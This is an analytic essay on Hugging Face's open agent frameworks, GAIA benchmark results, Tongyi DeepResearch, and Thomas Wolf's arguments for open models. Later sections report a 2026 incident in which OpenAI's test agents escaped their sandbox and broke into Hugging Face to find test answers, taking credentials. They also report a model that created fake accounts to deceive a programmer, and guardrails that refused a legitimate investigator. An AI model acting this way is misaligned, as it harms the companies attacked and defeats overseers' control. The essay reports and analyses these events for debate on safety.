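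Models get these savings only if they use what the format allows. Yen and colleagues note that Open Deep Research lets a model make several tool calls in one step, for instance with a loop, but that the models they tested did not. An agent that writes one search per script gains little from composability, the main reason Hugging Face gave for using code. Later tests thus support using code for large batches of independent calls, but they do not explain the drop from 55% to 33% that Hugging Face saw when it switched Open Deep Research to JSON. Neither study repeated that comparison.

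### Open models

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reported GAIA scores with open-weight models, which Hugging Face's launch post had not included. DeepSeek V3 scored 28.5% and DeepSeek R1 24.9%, or 47 and 41 correct answers, compared with 91 for o1 in Hugging Face's run. Simply replacing the closed model with an open one would have roughly halved the agent's score.

The R1 figure may be hard to reproduce. One company that served the model online switched to a newer version without changing the name, so two tests of "DeepSeek R1" may have used different models. Open weights avoid this problem only for people who run the model themselves or know exactly which version a provider is using.

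A low score in Open Deep Research also does not prove that a model is weak, since Opus 4.1 got the same 28.5% as V3. With the generalist agent, which gives a fairer impression, V3 reached 36.4% and R1 30.3%, around the level of Gemini 2.0 Flash and well below the best closed models. V3 solved none of the 26 hardest questions.

The DeepSeek models were general-purpose models that their makers had not built for web research. Alibaba's Tongyi Lab took a different approach, which its team describes in the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025). It trained an open-weight model for the task itself, in four stages:

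1. The team began with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a model with 30.5 billion parameters, of which about 3.3 billion are active for any one token.
2. It continued the model's basic training, in which a model learns to predict the next token, on large numbers of artificial examples of agents at work. These covered how to break up a question, draw conclusions from search results and choose between possible next steps. The examples grew from at most 32,000 tokens to 128,000.
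3. It then trained the model to imitate selected demonstrations of complete research runs.
4. Finally, it used reinforcement learning on research questions with checkable answers. The team tested its methods in a simulated web environment before moving to the real web, where every search costs money and pages keep changing.

Other models generated the questions and examples, so the team did not have to pay people to write them. This makes the work easier to reproduce, because research questions with reliable answers are slow and expensive to write by hand.

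The team kept the framework simple, arguing that elaborate frameworks risk becoming obsolete as models improve. It follows the ReAct loop, in which the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. The five tools are a search engine, a page reader, Google Scholar, a file reader and a Python interpreter. To save memory, the model can work from the question, a report that it keeps updating, and its latest action and result, instead of rereading the entire run at every step. A similar method could have helped early users of Open Deep Research when their requests grew to several hundred thousand tokens.

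Tongyi DeepResearch, for which Alibaba released both the model and the framework, scored 70.9% on GAIA. The score isn't exactly comparable with the leaderboard's figures, because the setups differed and the question sets may have too. Still, it is about 46 points above R1 in Open Deep Research. The result shows that a research agent can do well without writing every action in code, as long as it can run Python when it needs to.

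Hugging Face had thought that what open research agents lacked was a framework. The Tongyi result suggests that training mattered more, as OpenAI's description of its own method had already implied. How much more is uncertain, since the GAIA score does not separate the effect of training from that of the tools and the memory system. Running the untrained base model in the same loop would help to answer this. By October 2025, people could run a capable research agent without depending on a closed model, as Hugging Face had more broadly hoped, but it had taken a large company's training program to make this possible.

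### The two projects in 2026

Hugging Face was still developing smolagents in May 2026, when it released version 1.26.0. The project's central idea, having agents call tools through code, has also spread. Patel and colleagues point to the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, whose agent platform now offers this as an experimental feature.

Open Deep Research has become a common test subject, and its open code makes such studies much easier. The Princeton team and Yen and colleagues both tested it, and the company Atla used it in *Why Deep Research Agents Fail* to study why research agents fail on GAIA.

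Open Deep Research has fallen far behind the best agents. In July 2026 the best GAIA score in Steel.dev's list of benchmark records was 92.36%, compared with 62.8% for Open Deep Research, though the higher score may come from different questions than the 165 public ones. Human annotators scored 92% when the benchmark was new. Open Deep Research might do better with the models of late 2026, but the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* is unlikely to show this soon. Its team has stopped adding new models while it studies how reliable agents are, and the newest model it tried in Open Deep Research dates from September 2025.

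## Wolf's case for open agents, from 2025 to the attack on Hugging Face in 2026

Thomas Wolf wants three things to be open: the framework code that turns a model into an agent, the model's weights, and research on making models safe. Each can be open without the others, so an argument for opening one may not apply to the other two. Open Deep Research used open framework code to run o1, a closed model. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 but withheld some of its training data. A company can also publish its safety research while selling access to a closed model.

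### Frameworks and the course

Wolf has argued for open frameworks mostly together with colleagues. The Open Deep Research team, which included him, ended its February 2025 announcement with the hope that anyone could run such an agent at home with a model of their choice. A lawyer could then have an agent search confidential files without sending them to an outside company. Framework code alone doesn't keep files private, because an agent that uses o1 sends every page and file it reads to OpenAI. Even with a local model, the agent's web searches still leave the machine.

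Wolf also promoted the approach by teaching it with Roucher in *Building Code Agents with Hugging Face smolagents*, a 44-minute online course from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The course compares code agents with agents that call tools one at a time, covers safe ways to run the code, and ends with a system of several agents that turns web research into an interactive report. According to the course description, code lets a model "lay out an entire plan of action at once", which makes the results more reliable. In web research, though, a model can rarely plan that far ahead, so the lesson on tracing and evaluating an agent is probably more useful than that claim.

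Some of Wolf's colleagues were more worried about agents than he was. In February 2025, four Hugging Face researchers, including Mitchell and Ghosh, published *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They argued that the risk to people grows as they hand over more control. One of their examples is from 1980, when American warning systems falsely reported a Soviet missile attack and people discovered the error by checking other sources. They found no clear benefit in full autonomy and preferred systems in which a person keeps some control. The highest level on their scale of autonomy, which resembles the scale in the smolagents launch post, is a system that creates and runs new code.

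A smolagents code agent creates and runs new code within limits that a developer sets, so it need not be fully autonomous in the sense that worried Mitchell and colleagues. But because the framework is open, users can remove these limits as easily as they can add them, including a requirement that a person approve each action.

Wolf seems to accept part of the argument for human control. In an interview for The Next Web's *Hugging Face built a $4.5 billion empire on free AI models* (2026), he said companies still need skilled people "to set the context for AI and to follow these agents". He had also recently let more than 100 agents collaborate freely for a week on an open project, and they made Google's Gemma 4 model run five times faster. Nobody can follow 100 agents step by step, but in a project like this people can at least measure the result. That is much harder when an agent's mistakes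 do damage along the way.

### Resilience

Wolf's best-developed argument concerns model weights. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that DeepSeek's models were less of an advance than they seemed and that the United States should keep restricting chip exports to China. Wolf replied in a post, which was read on a podcast as *Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face on Dario's "On DeepSeek and Export Controls"*. He objected that Amodei's comparison rested mostly on unpublished tests, so outsiders had little reason to trust it. He also thought Amodei's description of a race between two countries would make sense only if both companies' models were closed. People anywhere could download DeepSeek's model and run it without sending data to China, and they had already published several hundred adapted versions.

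The second objection is right about who can use a model after its release, but it is a weaker answer to Amodei's point about who can build the next one, because that still takes large numbers of chips.

Wolf then argued that people overlook how open models can protect against outages. He asked readers to imagine that all internet traffic passed through one company's data centers, so that a single outage would cut off the whole world. He said people will need protection against the same kind of failure as they come to rely on AI for everyday tasks. With open weights, many independent companies can run the same model, and people can run smaller models on their own devices.

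Wolf compared the danger to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, but that example supports his argument only in part. CrowdStrike's security software ran on customers' own computers, and it failed because the company sent a faulty update to millions of them at once. A flaw in a popular open model could also affect many users, although nobody can force an update onto copies they have already downloaded. Open weights are therefore a good protection against a supplier's mistakes, but they also prevent anyone from withdrawing a model that turns out to be dangerous.

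Agents benefit less than chatbots do from running on local weights. A research agent still needs an internet connection to search the web, and Open Deep Research scored considerably lower with an open model than with o1.

By June 2026 Wolf had extended the argument beyond accidents, saying that open models keep intelligence available whatever any single actor decides. The US Department of Commerce provided an example that month by imposing restrictions on Anthropic, which it later lifted, according to it-daily's *Hugging Face Calls Autonomous OpenAI Model Attack a Wake Up Call* (2026).

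Wolf uses closed models himself. In a postscript to his reply to Amodei, he called Anthropic's Claude "my default LLM for complex coding". That is consistent with arguing for an open alternative, but it suggests that in early 2025 open models were not yet good enough for his own hardest work. By the summer of 2026 he thought the gap had narrowed. He told The Next Web that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was "surprisingly close" to Claude Opus 4.8.

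### The attack in July 2026

On 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) later explained that they had escaped from an isolated test environment and were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had made both less likely to refuse hacking tasks to measure their maximum capability.

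Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. The agents had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that they had tampered with public models or datasets.

The company used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading models through commercial services, but their guardrails, which block dangerous requests, could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. The attack data, including the credentials it contained, never left the company.

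Hugging Face credits its AI-assisted monitoring with detecting the intrusion, without naming the model behind it, and says it used GLM-5.2 for the analysis that followed. Some news reports gave the open model a larger role. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, wrote that Hugging Face could detect the intrusion only with a Chinese open-weight model.

Wolf saw the refusals as the main lesson. On 21 July he wrote on X that defenders need "near-frontier tools within hours or even minutes", and that a company under attack should not have to apply to a vetted access program first. He also thanked OpenAI for its transparency, but The Stack's *We can't build a secure sandbox nor monitor our own model tests* called OpenAI's report "exceptionally detail-thin".

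Wolf developed his position in the Financial Times on 10 September. According to the Chinese journalist Bao, in *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文*, Wolf wrote that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack and that three kinds of defense had failed:

- The sandbox did not keep the agents away from the internet.
- The guardrails that were supposed to monitor the agents' behavior did not stop them.
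- Alignment training, which is meant to make a model refuse harmful actions by itself, did not hold once the other two had failed.

Wolf did not think the attack was a one-off. Anthropic and Meta had since reported escapes of their own, and he was more troubled by a case in which Anthropic's Mythos model created fake online accounts to persuade a programmer to accept malicious code. He noted that no model in these cases concluded that deception or intrusion was unacceptable. In his view, if developers don't address that problem, they are only containing models that remain fundamentally flawed.

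Wolf concluded that developers should share their safety and alignment research, so that each can learn from the others' failures, and that they should build open-weight models for defense and get them into wide use before the next attack. He also announced that Hugging Face was forming an Open Alignment team to work on the safety and alignment of open models, including cybersecurity. He thought the field needed 100 times as much transparency and research, a figure best read as a call to action, since nobody has a measure of either.

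### Weights, frameworks or neither

The attack is evidence for open weights, because an open-weight model did a job that closed models had refused. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, went further in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) and called it a clear example of how open models make cyber defense easier. But a closed model with different guardrails could have done the same job.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the Trump administration had made American companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. In Fortune (2026), David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, says the guardrails "actually impaired defensive security". He proposed that American models no longer be limited on tasks that Chinese models perform freely. A government could make that change without any company releasing its weights. Hugging Face wrote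 that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Vetted access is another way to give defenders a capable model. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its program for trusted security teams after the attack. Wolf objects that such programs are too slow in an emergency. However, Hugging Face itself advises defenders to choose and test an open model before an incident, and a company that plans that far ahead could apply for vetted access at the same time. Open weights would still let the company keep the evidence on its own machines, and no supplier could refuse a request or cancel an account halfway through an investigation. But the defender needs hardware that can run a large model, which many small companies don't have.

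Attackers can download the same weights. Perrigo notes that they can sometimes remove a model's guardrails, and that tracing or destroying every copy is almost impossible after a release. Ella Markianos adds in Platformer that a company can suspend the account of someone who misuses a closed model and report them to the police. She thinks it plausible that an open model as capable as Mythos would help hackers more than defenders.

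The models that attacked Hugging Face were closed, as defenders of open weights can point out in reply, but that may only reflect which models were the most capable at the time. According to Perrigo, open models were widely thought in July to be three to six months behind the attacking models, which means they would catch up between about October 2026 and January 2027.

The investigation also does not show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. GLM-5.2 was good enough to read the log of an attack by a stronger model, but reading a log afterwards may be much easier than stopping the attack. Wolf's proposed defensive models raise the same question, because a model that understands attacks well enough to stop them will probably also help someone carry them out, and its developer cannot restrict a public download to defenders.

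Amodei denied ever having called for a ban on open-weight models and said that governments should test all models above a certain level of ability, open or closed, before release. This would avoid deciding the question in advance and would at least produce evidence about particular models. Testing would matter more for open models, because a developer who discovers a danger after release can change a closed model but cannot recall an open model's weights.

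The attack provides hardly any evidence in favor of open frameworks. Hugging Face did not say which framework ran its analysis agents, and the obstacle was the guardrails on the models. Bao reports that the commercial tool that failed was built on Anthropic's Claude Code and that Hugging Face replaced it with Nvidia's extension of GLM-5.2, whereas Hugging Face named only GLM-5.2 in its disclosure. In both accounts, the solution was to change the model. Frameworks that work with many models, such as smolagents, make that easier, but closed software can offer the same choice.

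The agents' behavior is a problem for both open and closed systems. Platformer argued that models' abilities are outpacing efforts to align them. It said that OpenAI left its models essentially unattended for days, and that they broke into another company because developers train models to achieve objectives. An equally capable open model in an open framework could do the same, and being able to read the framework's code would not stop it. Mitchell and colleagues had warned of something close to this 17 months earlier, although OpenAI never chose to give its agents the freedom they took.

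Wolf's call for open safety research is the part of his case that addresses this problem, but more sharing probably would not have prevented the July attack. The agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw, OpenAI had deliberately switched off some of its usual protections for the test, and its staff took days to notice. Better monitoring would probably have helped more than publishing more alignment research.

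Sharing findings could still help other companies avoid a repeat, and it does not require open weights. OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess its models' behavior and publish their findings. But outsiders can study a closed model only as far as its owner allows, and OpenAI has since encrypted the prototype and restricted access to it. Releasing the weights would have let any researcher look for the causes of the behavior, but it would also have let criminals use the model. Open Alignment will face a milder form of this trade-off because it plans to work on models that are already public.

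### Interests and ownership

Hugging Face has a commercial interest in the outcome of this debate. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) complains that self-interest has taken over on all sides. Free models threaten the high valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia benefits if many companies train models and none grows strong enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face runs the platform where people share those models, and Artzi points out that after the attack it asked OpenAI for what looked like a $100 million gift to that platform. Artzi, a Cornell professor, discloses that he also works for Google DeepMind and that his own research depends on open models.

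Artzi thinks both sides have serious arguments. Open models can spread power more widely and protect privacy by running on people's own devices. In favor of closed models, he compares guardrails to locking a pistol in a cabinet instead of leaving it on the table, which makes a difference even though the lock can fail. He adds that a victim can hold the owner of a closed model responsible, as Hugging Face did with OpenAI.

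Artzi's question about money is harder for Wolf to answer. Volunteers can write open-source software in their spare time, but somebody has to pay for the chips and electricity to train a large model. Artzi suspects that Chinese industrial policy supports many of the open models, though he acknowledges that outsiders can't be sure. If the companies behind them stopped releasing weights, users would keep the models they had, but those would fall behind as attackers got better ones. Wolf's resilience argument is therefore much stronger for existing models than for future ones.

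In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion and promised to keep it open to all models and competing chips. The Justice Department has been asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). If the deal goes through, Nvidia could not take back weights that people have already downloaded, but the main place to find new ones would depend on Nvidia's decisions. The deal still needs regulatory approval. The companies expect to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026).
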